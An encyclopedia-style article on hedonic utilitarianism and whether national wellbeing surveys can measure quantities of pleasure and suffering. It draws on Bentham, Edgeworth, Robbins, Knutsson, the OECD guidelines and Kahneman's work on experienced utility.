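# Measuring wellbeing across populations: hedonic welfare and the reliability of national wellbeing surveys

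## Hedonic welfare and what wellbeing surveys ask

In a wellbeing survey, a sample of a country's people rate their lives and feelings, usually from 0 to 10. National statistical offices run these surveys alongside those on income and employment. Governments use the results to track trends, compare groups and sometimes choose between policies. International happiness rankings use the same kind of data.

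The survey averages look like a measure of the pleasure and suffering in a population. Hedonic utilitarianism, an ethical theory that goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, judges a population's condition by these feelings. To tell whether one country is better off than another, or whether a policy has done any good, a hedonic utilitarian needs amounts of feeling that can be compared between people and added up. Economists, psychologists and philosophers still dispute whether an average such as 7.2 out of 10 provides such amounts.

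### Welfare, and three theories of it

A person's welfare, or wellbeing, is what is good for that person in itself, not merely as a means to something else. Money is useful only for what it brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes welfare from other kinds of value with the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good, but not good *for* the painting. Welfare can also be negative. For someone in terrible agony that will never end, life is worse than no life at all.

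Philosophers disagree about what welfare is, and most still use the classification of theories from Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). Hedonists hold that a life goes well exactly to the extent that its pleasant experience outweighs its unpleasant experience. Pleasant experience includes the pleasure of solving a problem or talking to a friend, as well as that of food and sex. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, being a good parent or developing one's abilities, are good for people whether or not they want them.

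*Deceived Businessman* (Weijers, 2017) describes a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan on which these theories disagree. Two businessmen die believing that they had everything they wanted: a loving wife, adoring children, a successful firm and the respect of the community. One of them was right, but the other was completely wrong and never found out, so the two lives felt exactly the same from the inside.

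For a hedonist the two lives were equally good. A desire theorist will usually disagree, because the deceived man wanted to be loved and only believed that he was. Parfit makes the general point that if I strongly want not to be deceived, being deceived is bad for me even if I never find out. An objective list theorist can reach the same verdict, but sees the badness of deception as the reason people don't want it, not as a result of their not wanting it.

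Most people prefer the undeceived life, and philosophers have used that preference against hedonism. *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* argues that the structure of the thought experiment makes it unreliable evidence about welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more general hedonist reply when discussing Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives its user any experiences they like while they lie plugged into it. Pleasure tends to come to people who are absorbed in other things and value them for their own sake, so hedonists should expect people to care about real love and real achievement. Hedonists can treat that attitude as useful without treating it as evidence about what welfare is, but neither side has a decisive argument.

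A survey interviewer would have recorded the same scores for both businessmen. This is no problem for hedonists, but desire theorists and objective list theorists have to accept that asking the deceived man any question about how his life was going would not have revealed what he lacked.

### The greatest sum of pleasure minus suffering

Hedonism is a theory about how well a single life goes. To judge a whole population, hedonic utilitarians add lives together and consider the best outcome to be the one with the greatest sum of pleasure minus suffering, whoever feels it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick explained in *Methods of Ethics* that this requires every feeling to have a quantity, which is positive, negative or perhaps zero. A pain must cancel an equal amount of pleasure, and it must be possible to weigh any feeling, at least roughly, against any other.

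In modern notation, let *h*ᵢ(*t*) stand for how good the experience of individual *i* feels at moment *t*, with positive values for pleasant experience and negative values for unpleasant experience. Economists and psychologists call this quantity experienced utility, to keep it apart from how much people want an experience or how they remember it. The hedonic total is then

Σᵢ ∫ *h*ᵢ(*t*) d*t*

or in words: add up each individual's feeling over time, then add up the individuals. Both intensity and duration count. An hour at +3 followed by half an hour at −4 comes to +1, the same as a single mildly pleasant hour at +1.

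Feelings count equally in the sum, no matter whose they are. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, concludes that giving a benefit to five people counts five times as much as giving the same benefit to one. Sidgwick thought it "arbitrary and unreasonable" to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being, so animals and people not yet born also count. Population size matters too. Ten million people averaging 6 units each have a total of 60 million, while twelve million averaging 5.5 have 66 million, so by this standard the larger, slightly less happy population is the better outcome.

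Sidgwick acknowledged that the theory assumes feelings have comparable quantities. Trying to maximise a sum of things with no common measure would be "a mathematical absurdity", he wrote, so any good objection to this assumption is also an objection to the theory. He also admitted that the formula looks grotesquely exact beside the rough guesses people have to make, but he thought they should still be as accurate as they could.

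### What the questionnaires contain

The surveys measure subjective wellbeing, meaning what people report about their own lives and feelings. This includes more than pleasure and suffering. The current official definitions come from guidelines for statistical offices that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, issued in 2013 and revised in 2025. The opening chapter of the new edition, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), divides subjective wellbeing into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) gives the exact wording of the questions.

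Life evaluation is a person's judgement of their life as a whole. The standard question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", where 0 means not at all satisfied and 10 means completely satisfied. (*Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) names the Cantril ladder, on which people place their lives between the worst and the best possible, as the other common format.)

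Affect means feelings and moods over a moment or a day. Interviewers ask people to think about yesterday, then ask "How about happy?" and repeat the question for worried, calm, sad and so on.

In its guidelines, the OECD uses "eudaimonia", a Greek word for living well, to mean a sense of purpose, competence and growth. For this measure, people rate how far they feel "the things you do in your life are worthwhile". The OECD warns translators not to turn this into the different question of whether life is worth living.

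Of these components, affect is the closest to what a hedonist wants to measure. In *The measurement of wellbeing*, the philosopher Michael Plant (2019) points out that if happiness is a positive balance of enjoyment over suffering, life evaluations do not measure it directly. They record how people feel about their lives rather than how happy they feel during them. The OECD's instructions to interviewers support this point by describing the life satisfaction question as a way to get a considered judgement rather than the respondent's current emotional state.

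But life satisfaction is the component that countries collect most consistently. In an annex to the guidelines, the OECD (2025) reports that 89% of its member states included it in their official statistics as of 2023, and that over 80% collected it every year. Members measured life satisfaction largely in a common format, but their methods for measuring affect still varied a good deal.

The 2025 revision also gave affect less space in the core module, the short set of questions that the OECD wants countries to ask at least annually. Three of the five questions in the 2013 version were about how happy, worried and depressed people had felt the day before. The new version, which takes about a minute, drops those three. It keeps the life satisfaction and worthwhile questions and adds a third, "Over the past 7 days, how would you rate your pain on average?", where 10 is the worst imaginable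 pain.

The OECD made the change mostly for practical reasons. Yesterday may have been an unusual day for any one person, so questions about yesterday give a fair picture of a country only when a survey has at least 2,000 respondents, and preferably 5,000 or more. Many surveys are smaller than that. The OECD still recommends the old affect questions for surveys that can afford them. It chose pain as one well-tested example of an affective state, and says that pain does not stand in for affect as a whole. Still, a country that asks only the core questions will learn something about suffering without measuring pleasure directly.

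Even the fuller set of affect questions does not fully measure experienced utility. The scale runs from 0, not feeling something "at all", to 10, feeling it "all of the time", so it measures how much of the day someone had a feeling. Someone who was mildly worried all day and someone who spent the day in dread could both answer 10. The OECD combines these items into an "affect balance", the average of four positive items minus the average of five negative ones, which ranges from −10 to +10. It advises against including the pain question, partly because that question, unlike the others, measures intensity.

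### What kind of number a score is

A survey score may not support the same arithmetic as a weight or a temperature. Numbers on an *ordinal* scale give only an order. Places in a race, for example, show that the second runner beat the third, but not by how much. Averages of ordinal numbers can therefore mislead. Suppose one club's two runners come first and fourth, and another club's come second and third. Both clubs have an average place of 2.5, but if the first three runners finished within seconds of each other and the fourth finished an hour later, the first club's average time was far slower.

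On an *interval* scale, the differences between values are also meaningful. The gap between 10 and 15 degrees Celsius is the same as the gap between 25 and 30, so it makes sense to average temperatures and compare changes in them. But zero Celsius is just the point at which water freezes, so a 20-degree day is not twice as hot as a 10-degree day. A *ratio* scale also has a true zero. Zero kilograms is no weight, 20 kilograms is twice 10, and the weight of a lorry's load is the sum of the weights of the items in it.

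If a hedonist only wants to compare the average feeling of two countries, an interval scale is enough. Comparing totals for populations of different sizes also requires knowing where zero is. If 100 people all score 6 and 150 people all score 5, the raw scores add up to 600 and 750, so the larger group comes out ahead. But if the neutral point, the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, is 4, each person in the smaller group is 2 points above neutral and each person in the larger group is 1 point above. The totals are then 200 and 150, so the smaller group comes out ahead.

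Researchers on happiness more often contrast ordinal data with "cardinal" data. Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, breaks cardinality into two properties, linearity and comparability. Linearity means that each step on the scale stands for the same change in feeling, and comparability means that a given number stands for the same feeling in different people and at different times. Both depend on the reporting function, the rule a person uses to turn a feeling into a number. This rule may not be simple. Somebody might use a happiness scale the way seismologists use the Richter scale, so that each extra point stands for ten times as much happiness.

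Plant compares survey answers to measuring sticks, which can be crooked or differ in length. No measuring stick is perfect, so he suggests asking whether the flaws in survey answers are large enough to change the conclusions people draw from them. That seems a better question than whether the scale is ordinal or cardinal, though answering it requires evidence about how people use the numbers.

### Reliability and validity

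Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Validity is the degree to which it captures what it is meant to capture. Plant's 2019 essay illustrates the difference with bathroom scales. Scales that show a random number every time someone steps on them are not reliable. Working scales used to measure height are reliable but not valid, because they show the same number every morning but that number isn't the person's height. A measure has to be reliable to be valid, but reliability alone is not enough.

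Random errors distort national averages less than systematic errors do. In a large random sample, people who happen to answer a point too high cancel out people who happen to answer a point too low. Systematic errors remain however large the sample is, so if Finns as a group used the scale differently from everybody else, interviewing more Finns would not correct Finland's average.

Validity also depends on what the score is supposed to measure. The life satisfaction question could be an excellent measure of how people judge their lives but a poor measure of how much pleasure and suffering they experience.

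### The conditions a score has to meet

A survey score can stand for a quantity of welfare, as hedonists understand welfare, only if all of the following hold.

1. Pleasure and suffering are quantities, and there is some common measure on which they offset each other. Without this there is nothing for the score to represent.
2. The score follows feeling. If people answer mainly by looking at their income or their achievements, it measures something else.
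3. People give the same answer when nothing relevant in their lives has changed, or at least their errors are random enough to cancel out in a large sample.
4. The steps are equal. In the example that Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, use, going from 4 to 5 has to be the same size of change as going from 8 to 9. The OECD prefers numbered scales to worded ones partly because numbers encourage people to think of the steps as equal, which is some help but doesn't show that they do.
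5. A given number means the same thing to different people, in different languages and in different years.
6. The neutral point has a known place on the scale. Averages can do without this, but totals for populations of different sizes cannot, and neither can WELLBYs (one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year) when a policy changes how long people live.
7. The figures cover everyone who feels. Many social surveys start at age 15 or 16, and the OECD rules out answers given on another person's behalf. That leaves out young children, adults who cannot answer for themselves, and all the animals that Sidgwick wanted to count.

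## Whether pleasure and suffering are quantities that can be added

A national happiness average can be misleading if people use the numbers differently from one another, or if feelings don't come in amounts. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that studies wellbeing, treats these as separate problems. Better questionnaires might help with the first but can't solve the second. If happiness can be ranked but not measured in amounts, then Finland's average of 7.889 out of 10 in the 2021 World Happiness Report doesn't represent an average amount of happiness.

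The case for adding feelings up rests on four premises:

1. Feelings vary in intensity, so one pain can be worse than another.
2. Differences in intensity have sizes, so one pain can be worse than another by a lot or a little.
3. Pleasure and pain lie on a single dimension with a zero between them.
4. These sizes can be compared between individuals.

One can accept some of these and reject the rest. Someone who accepts only the first can rank pains but can't add them up, just as runners' places in a race don't add up to a time.

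### Bentham's list

Jeremy Bentham explained how to add up pleasures and pains in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). For one person, the value of a pleasure or pain depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. Anyone judging an act should also consider its fecundity, the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow; its purity, the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not; and its extent, the number of people who feel the effects. The procedure is to add up one person's pleasures, subtract their pains, repeat this for everyone else affected and add the results together. Bentham did not expect people to do this before every decision, but he thought their judgements would become more exact the closer they came to it.

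Only three items on Bentham's list, intensity, duration and extent, describe the feelings that a hedonic total adds up. Certainty and nearness matter when someone is weighing future feelings, and Bentham regarded fecundity and purity as properties of the act. A clock can measure duration and a census can count the people affected, but Bentham offered no way to measure intensity. He observed that people who value a piece of land never consider how intense the pleasures from it will be, because that depends on what each owner does with it.

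Bentham had doubts about adding the feelings of different people. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) opens with a passage in which he objects that one man's happiness will never be another's: "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears".

### Edgeworth's unit of pleasure

A migraine is clearly worse than a paper cut, but it is less obvious that all pleasant feelings share something that they can have more or less of. The pleasures of eating, reading and helping a friend don't feel much alike. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth dealt with this by using "pleasure" to mean "preferable feeling" in general. This gives all pleasures a common feature, being preferable, but it also defines pleasure in terms of preference, which is awkward for hedonists who want to explain welfare without appealing to preferences.

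Edgeworth wanted to measure pleasures in units as well as rank them. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), he was trying to make utilitarianism an exact science based on evolutionary biology and psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. Psychophysicists such as Gustav Fechner had measured sensations by the smallest differences people could notice. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure the same way. His unit of intensity is the just-perceivable increment, the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice, and he treats all such increments as equal.

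He called this principle "incapable of proof", but offered an argument for it. If someone prefers one just-perceivable increment to another, it must be because the preferred one is more pleasurable. But then it must contain at least two just-perceivable increments, so it isn't a single increment.

The argument assumes that any extra pleasure must amount to at least one noticeable step. Knutsson (2016), a philosopher sceptical of hedonic sums, reports an example that makes this assumption doubtful. It comes from the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, a modern defender of this kind of unit. A person notices no difference between states A and B, and none between B and C, but notices that C is worse than A. At least one of the unnoticed differences must then be real. Tännsjö concludes that B is slightly worse than A and slightly better than C, and that such indirectly noticeable differences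 should count too. This keeps the order of the states consistent, but it also means that feelings can differ by less than a noticeable step. Two noticeable steps might therefore differ in size without anyone being able to tell.

Noticeable steps in a physical quantity are clearly unequal. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 may need a difference of 20 grams to tell a kilogram from something heavier. Edgeworth accepted that physicists don't use noticeable steps as units, but argued, "not without hesitation", that they are the appropriate unit for pleasure. There is no independent measure of pleasure that could show whether he was right.

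He compared the principle to the rule in probability theory that treats cases as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. He also thought the principle held fully only "in the limit of perfect evolution". For example, people as they are now care less about a pleasure merely because it is in the future.

Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter" to show what measuring pleasure would mean. The machine continuously records the height of a person's pleasure on a moving sheet, and the area between the curve and the zero line is the amount of happiness over the period. He worried that an hour might contain more experience for one person than for another, and suggested multiplying the height by the rate of thought and feeling. If one state is three steps above zero and another is two, and the first runs twice as fast, they score six and two.

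### A worked example of the counting rule

Suppose Maya and Tom each take a warm bath for ten minutes while Ines has a toothache. All three can say how many just-noticeable steps separate how they feel now from neutral.

| Person | Steps from neutral | Minutes | Step-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | +12 | 10 | +120 |
| Tom | +4 | 10 | +40 |
| Ines | −15 | 10 | −150 |
| Total | | | +10 |

Maya scores +120, Tom +40 and Ines −150, so the ten minutes come out slightly good overall, at +10. But if a step of pain is a tenth bigger than a step of pleasure, Ines's score falls to −165 and the total to −5. If all three have placed neutral one step too low, their scores become +110, +30 and −160, and the total is −20. Maya's score may also be higher than Tom's only because she can distinguish finer degrees of comfort, not because she is enjoying her bath more. In that case her steps may be a third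 the size of his, which would reduce her score to +40 and the total to −70.

Maya's case is the best-known objection to the rule. As Knutsson puts it, someone who can perceive twice as many increments of displeasure need not be suffering twice as badly, because they may only be making finer distinctions. An experienced wine taster can tell apart twenty wines that taste the same to a beginner, but that doesn't prove the taster enjoys wine twenty times as much.

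Tännsjö replies that classical utilitarians should accept the result. He argues that once unnoticed differences are also counted, the rule favours people who are more sensitive rather than people who discriminate finely, and that this is no objection if pleasure and displeasure are what matter. But his reply works only if the number of increments equals the amount of feeling, which is the point in dispute.

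Edgeworth argued that the greatest total happiness requires giving more means to people with more capacity for pleasure, which he thought rose with evolution. He held that people with equal capacity should get equal shares. In a famine, he would divide things equally even between people whose capacities differed, because he thought no refined pleasure could make up for severe deprivation.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has since turned the unit into a survey method. In *Happiness surveys* (1996), he argued that happiness is inherently cardinal and comparable between people, although hard to measure, and he tried out a questionnaire based on just-perceivable increments. He had respondents compare it with ordinary happiness questions to show that it was better. In *Happiness* (2022), he still recommends the method for small samples, with traditional questions for large ones.

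A questionnaire like this improves on ratings such as "very happy" or "7 out of 10" because it gives every respondent the same instruction for choosing a number. But respondents can judge only whether the questions suit their own feelings, not whether their smallest noticeable step is the same size as anyone else's. Their approval therefore isn't evidence that the steps are equal, which they must be for the answers to be comparable.

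### Pleasure and pain on one scale

A net total also requires pleasures to offset pains. The best reason to think they do is that people trade one for the other all the time. Derek Parfit gives the example of enduring intense cold on a mountain summit for a sublime view. He says that a pleasure is greater than a pain if the nature of the two experiences gives us reason to prefer having both to having neither. He thinks such comparisons are very imprecise, but that we can often make true ones.

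Parfit adds, however, that "greater" in this sense is normative. It means more worth choosing, whereas a hedonist needs it to describe an amount. Knutsson quotes Thomas Hurka's statement of the difficulty, which is that a pain may be "more intense" than a pleasure only in the sense that the pain is more bad than the pleasure is good, with no separate psychological fact behind the comparison. James Griffin had made a similar point in 1979, arguing that in some cases judging that a certain happiness just outweighs a certain unhappiness is the same as judging that one would now prefer to have both.

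If they are right, the hedonist's explanation is circular. A hedonist says a day was good because it contained more pleasure than pain. But if "more pleasure than pain" means that the day was worth having, it can't explain why the day was good.

Unless quantities of pleasure and suffering can be compared without judging how much they matter, it is also hard to tell hedonic utilitarianism from its rivals. Suppose two people disagree about whether ten pleasant hours make up for one hour of agony. One of them may think that the agony is a larger quantity, or may think that suffering matters more than an equal quantity of pleasure, which is a rival theory. Without a way to compare the quantities, nobody can tell whether the two people disagree about the amount of suffering or about how much it matters.

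Counting steps up and down from zero would avoid the circle, but only if a step of pain equals a step of pleasure. In a proposal that Knutsson also discusses, the philosopher Fred Feldman instead looks at how pleased or displeased someone is *about* things. In his example, Tom is pleased to be sitting on his deck and smelling the roses, and displeased about a speeding ticket. Each attitude gets a number, negative for displeasure, and the sum is how happy Tom is at that moment. This makes it easier to see pleasure and displeasure as opposites, because a person can be pleased or displeased about the same thing. This leaves open where the numbers come from, and Feldman himself would not take them very seriously.

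Everyday trade-offs show that people can compare pleasures and pains well enough to act, but not whether they are judging how much pleasure or pain there is or deciding what is worth having. Hedonic totals are therefore harder to justify when they weigh pleasure against pain than when they compare one pain with another.

### Robbins and comparisons between minds

Even if each person's feelings had definite sizes, we might still be unable to compare one person's with another's. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) opens with a passage on this problem by the economist William Stanley Jevons. He wrote that, for all we know, one mind is a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that we could never discover the difference if it were more susceptible in the same ratio to everything. Someone whose pleasures and pains were all a thousand times stronger than average would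 still make the same choices, because the balance between their own feelings would not change.

Edgeworth replied that comparing one's own pleasures at different times raises the same kind of difficulties as comparing the pleasures of different people, so if Jevons allowed the first comparison, he should allow the second. People know their own pleasures directly and have to infer those of others, but Edgeworth thought that more observations could make up for the lower accuracy. More observations can compensate for random errors, but they would not reveal a constant difference in susceptibility of the kind Jevons described.

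The economist Lionel Robbins made the best-known attack on such comparisons in *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He criticized an argument for redistribution that he said most English economists accepted. According to this argument, the more of something people have, the less they value an additional unit. An extra pound is therefore worth less to a rich man than to a poor man, so transferring it from rich to poor increases total satisfaction, provided that production does not fall.

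Robbins agreed that a person may value each additional unit of something less than the one before, but this describes how one person ranks their own options. Comparing what an extra pound is worth to a rich man and to a poor man requires measuring their satisfaction on a shared scale, and Robbins argued that no observation could provide such a measurement.

Lionel Robbins described two disputes. In the first, two people disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another at certain prices. They can settle it by asking A, or by offering A the choice and watching. In the second, they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000. Asking doesn't settle this, because A and B may each claim to get more. Testing their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction", and neither can learn about the other's mind by introspection.

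Robbins recognised that people compare one another's satisfaction every day, but he regarded these comparisons as conventions. Western democracies assume that people in similar circumstances are capable of equal satisfaction from equal incomes. If a visitor from another civilisation claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, we could laugh at him or get angry, but we could not show that he was wrong. Robbins accepted the democratic assumption because it was convenient, but he objected to calling it science.

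The example is less fanciful than it sounds. Edgeworth, in his views on evolution and the capacity for pleasure, also believed on poor evidence that one group deserved more because it felt more.

But Robbins asks for too much when he demands a direct test. There is no direct test of whether other people feel anything at all, yet nobody doubts that a colleague with a broken leg is in pain. The usual reasoning is that people have similar bodies and react to similar injuries in similar ways, so their feelings are probably similar too. Edgeworth cites the psychologist Alexander Bain's rule to this effect: "Accept identical objective marks as showing identical subjective states". Ng has also argued from evolutionary fitness that everybody's happiness can be measured on one scale.

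A thousandfold difference in feeling between two people with similar nervous systems would need some explanation, and so would the visitor's tenfold difference. Jevons raised the possibility of such a difference, but that is not a reason to believe it exists. This reasoning can't establish that two people feel exactly the same amount, and it gets weaker as the minds being compared become less alike. Brain measurements could help, but they wouldn't be enough on their own. As Knutsson points out, someone reading a real hedonimeter would first have to know which brain processes amount to twice as much suffering as others.

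Robbins later played down the dispute. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility: A Comment*, a 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, he called the practical implications of their differences "very slender". An article in Mises Wire, an outlet with little sympathy for interpersonal comparisons, points out that Robbins did not dismiss them as meaningless there. His original argument was about whether these comparisons were scientific, and a comparison can be reasonable without being a measurement. But a hedonic utilitarian who wants to publish national totals needs more than a reasonable convention.

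### Whether measurement needs something observable

Doubts about measuring happiness also led some philosophers and economists to a view of what welfare is. They reasoned that welfare must be measurable, and that the satisfaction of preferences can be measured but happiness cannot, so welfare must consist in getting what one wants. The philosopher Erik Angner traces this argument to a particular idea of measurement and rejects it.

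According to what philosophers call the representational theory, measurement starts from an order that anyone can observe. For length, we can lay rods side by side and see which sticks out further. If the order meets certain conditions, a mathematical proof shows that numbers can represent it. One condition is transitivity, which means that if rod A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. Choices seem to provide an observable order for preferences, but nothing similar exists for happiness.

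Angner replies that preferences fail the test too, because experiments have repeatedly found that people's choices break transitivity and change with the wording of the options. Angner also argues that scientists measure many things without an observable order of this kind. Doctors, for instance, measure blood pressure without first proving that it meets a set of axioms.

Psychologists mostly use another approach, psychometrics. They assume that something unobservable exists, such as anxiety or satisfaction, and propose a measure of it. Then they check whether the scores vary with other things as expected. Happiness scores, for example, rise when people fall in love and tend to agree with the ratings of friends and family. In *Psychometrics versus Representational Theory of Measurement*, Vessonen questions Angner's claim that nobody can consistently accept both approaches, and argues that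 they deal with different aspects of measurement.

Angner removes one reason for thinking that happiness can't be measured, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it can. He thinks the real danger is that happiness is too *easy* to measure, because researchers can produce a score that gives the results they expect and then mistake it for happiness in the sense that matters morally. Knutsson has a different reason for not being reassured by expected results, which is that the correct measure, if there is one, might not produce them. Sensible correlations are also little evidence that a score's units are equal, since a score that puts people in roughly the right order will correlate with love, grief and friends' opinions even if its steps are very uneven.

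### What rough comparisons can settle

Knutsson concludes that the facts about people's feelings are not enough to determine a hedonic total. In his example, Ann is suffering, and Ben, Chloe and Diana are each half as happy as Ann is miserable. Their total is −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. Doubling all the numbers gives 2, which only changes the unit. But if Ann's unit alone should be twice as big, the total is −4 + 3 = −1. To know whether the group is better or worse than neutral, we need one ratio scale for happiness and suffering that covers all four people, and Knutsson doesn't believe that feelings have enough structure to provide one.

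He would accept a rough comparison, such as "Ann is suffering roughly ten times as much as Ben is happy," if there were a fact that made it roughly true. He reports that most economists reject measurement of this strength, while philosophers are somewhat more optimistic. His main examples are wild animals and the far future, where minds differ greatly from one another, but his doubt about the structure of feelings also applies to humans.

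Outcomes can still be compared without adding up pleasure and suffering. Knutsson describes a version of utilitarianism by Joseph Mendola that uses only the order of feelings, from worse to better, and on which we should improve the worst moment of experience in the world. Another method is to judge which outcome is better as a whole. The philosopher Lars Bergström objects that this hardly seems utilitarian, since the outcome someone prefers need not be the one with the most happiness. Knutsson replies that if there is no greatest amount of happiness, a preference cannot fail to match it.

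The writer Brian Tomasik openly makes up numbers that reflect his own values and then does the arithmetic. If some suffering counts as −100, whether a pleasure counts as +1 or +100 is partly a value judgement. The advantage is that other people can see the numbers, and the result may surprise the person who chose them. Knutsson asks anyone who talks about net balances to say which of these things they are doing.

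Another position is that different people's feelings are partly comparable. A policy that makes some people happier and nobody less happy is an improvement, however their units of happiness compare. When some people gain and others lose, a rough limit on how much their units differ may be enough to judge the policy. Suppose one person's unit is at most twice as big as another's. A gain of 10 for Maya then outweighs a loss of 3 for Tom, because her gain is worth at least 5 of his units. If Tom lost 8, the answer would depend on the exact ratio between their units. In general, if units differ by a factor of at most *k*, a gain certainly outweighs a loss when it is more than *k* times as large.

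Large groups make the problem easier in another way. Let *h*ᵢ be person *i*'s feeling in that person's own units and *a*ᵢ the true size of those units. The average feeling in a country is then

mean(*a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ) = mean(*a*ᵢ) × mean(*h*ᵢ) + cov(*a*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ)

where the last term, the covariance, is positive if people with bigger units also tend to have higher scores. If two countries have the same average unit and the same covariance, the one with the higher average *h* also has the higher average feeling, however much individuals differ. So comparing countries doesn't require knowing how sensitive each person is. It does require that there be a true size for each person's units, which Knutsson doubts, and that sensitivity not differ systematically between the countries.

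## Measuring feelings as they happen

Edgeworth's hedonimeter was imaginary, but researchers can roughly approximate it by asking people how they feel in the moment. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman led the best-known attempt. *Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) argued that economists had been wrong to abandon Bentham's idea of utility as pleasure and pain, that researchers could measure experience, and that people's choices were an unreliable guide to it.

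Their first example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. An economist who inferred utility from his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good for him.

Kahneman and colleagues offered experienced utility as a standard for cases in which somebody has already judged that what matters about an outcome is how it feels. They did not endorse hedonism, the view that this is true of every outcome. Hedonists therefore have the most at stake in whether the method works.

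### Adding up a day

Kahneman and colleagues call the momentary feeling in the hedonic total "instant utility" and one person's sum of it over time "total experienced utility". Suppose Nadia is awake for 16 hours and her feelings stay constant within each of four episodes.

| Episode | Hours | Instant utility | Hours × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for her father | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Working | 8 | +3 | +24 |
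| Evening with friends | 4 | +4 | +16 |
| Lying awake with toothache | 2 | −4 | −8 |
| Total | 16 | | +32 |

Her day comes to +32, or an average of +2 per waking hour. Another two hours of toothache would bring the total down to +24.

Kahneman and colleagues worked out when this kind of sum is legitimate. They start from a profile, a record of how someone feels at each moment of a stretch of time, and set three conditions for judging which profiles are better overall:

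1. Adding a neutral stretch to a profile does not change its total utility.
2. Making any moment feel better never makes the total worse.
3. Replacing one part of a profile with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

They proved that a ranking of profiles meets these conditions if and only if it matches the ranking by

∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*

where *u*(*t*) is the rating at moment *t* and *v* is a function that turns ratings into amounts, with *v*(0) = 0. The ratings themselves only have to be in the right order and have zero in the right place. Nadia's −4 could therefore stand for much more feeling than her +4. If an hour of toothache is five times as bad as an hour with friends is good, the toothache counts for −40 instead of −8, and her total falls to 0.

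A fourth condition makes *v* unnecessary. If two profiles both improve by the same number of points for the same length of time, their ranking must stay the same. This amounts to assuming that all steps on the scale are equal, so the ratings can be used directly in the sum.

The first theorem seems to derive amounts of feeling from rankings alone, because the rankings it starts with cover whole profiles, including profiles of different lengths. If one hour at +5 is exactly as good as two hours at +2, then *v*(5) must be twice *v*(2). The sizes therefore come from someone's judgments about how to trade intensity against duration. Anyone who shares Knutsson's doubts about whether feelings have sizes will also doubt that there is a correct number of minutes with friends that makes up for a minute of toothache.

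Kahneman and colleagues argue that the third condition, separability, applies to feelings and not to activities. A brisk walk is more appealing after a morning at a desk than after a morning of tennis. In their view, this is consistent with separability because if the tennis player enjoys the walk less, the walk gets a lower rating, and the tennis doesn't need to be counted again.

They also assume time neutrality, meaning that it makes no difference when a feeling occurs, so a day that gets steadily better can have the same total as one that gets steadily worse. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, argues that separability and time neutrality both raise philosophical problems. Hedonists have a fairly good reply, which is that hope, dread and relief are feelings, so the ratings already include them. Someone who still prefers the improving day must care about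 the shape of a life apart from the feelings in it, which hedonists don't.

*Back to Kahneman*, a later critique of *Back to Bentham*, raises the more practical objection that suitable episodes may be hard to find, because ratings must capture everything relevant about how a moment feels and episodes must be independent of one another. A safari, for example, may give people pleasure for years afterwards when they tell stories about it, so rating only the trip would understate its value. This is a bigger problem for judging single events than for adding up whole lives, because a lifelong record would include the storytelling.

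### Why memory is not a substitute

It would be much cheaper to ask people afterwards how good or bad an experience was. Kahneman and colleagues call the answer remembered utility, and they describe several experiments in which it did not match the sum of what people felt from moment to moment.

In one of these, 32 people put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds, but participants then kept their hand in for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. Half the participants did the long trial first. Everyone used a different hand for each trial, with a seven-minute break between trials, and recorded their pain continuously on a scale from 0 to 14. Afterwards, the experimenters asked them which trial they would rather repeat.

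The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus 30 more seconds of it, yet 69% chose the long trial. Of the 21 people whose pain fell clearly during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. When the experimenters repeated the study with 37 new people who did not have to record their pain, 65% chose the long trial.

Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the peak-end rule. People rate an episode close to the average of its most intense and last moments, and its length makes little or no difference. The 21 people whose pain fell rated it 8.5 on average at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90 seconds. If 8.5 was also the peak, the short trial gets a peak-end score of 8.5 and the long one (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45, so the long trial seems less bad. But if the pain fell steadily, the extra 30 seconds added about 30 × 6.45 ≈ 190 point-seconds of pain.

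Most participants correctly remembered how long the trials had lasted, so forgetting does not explain the result. In unpublished experiments, Kahneman and colleagues found that people almost always choose the shorter of two such profiles when they see descriptions of both side by side. People think duration matters, but they leave it out when they judge from memory how bad something was.

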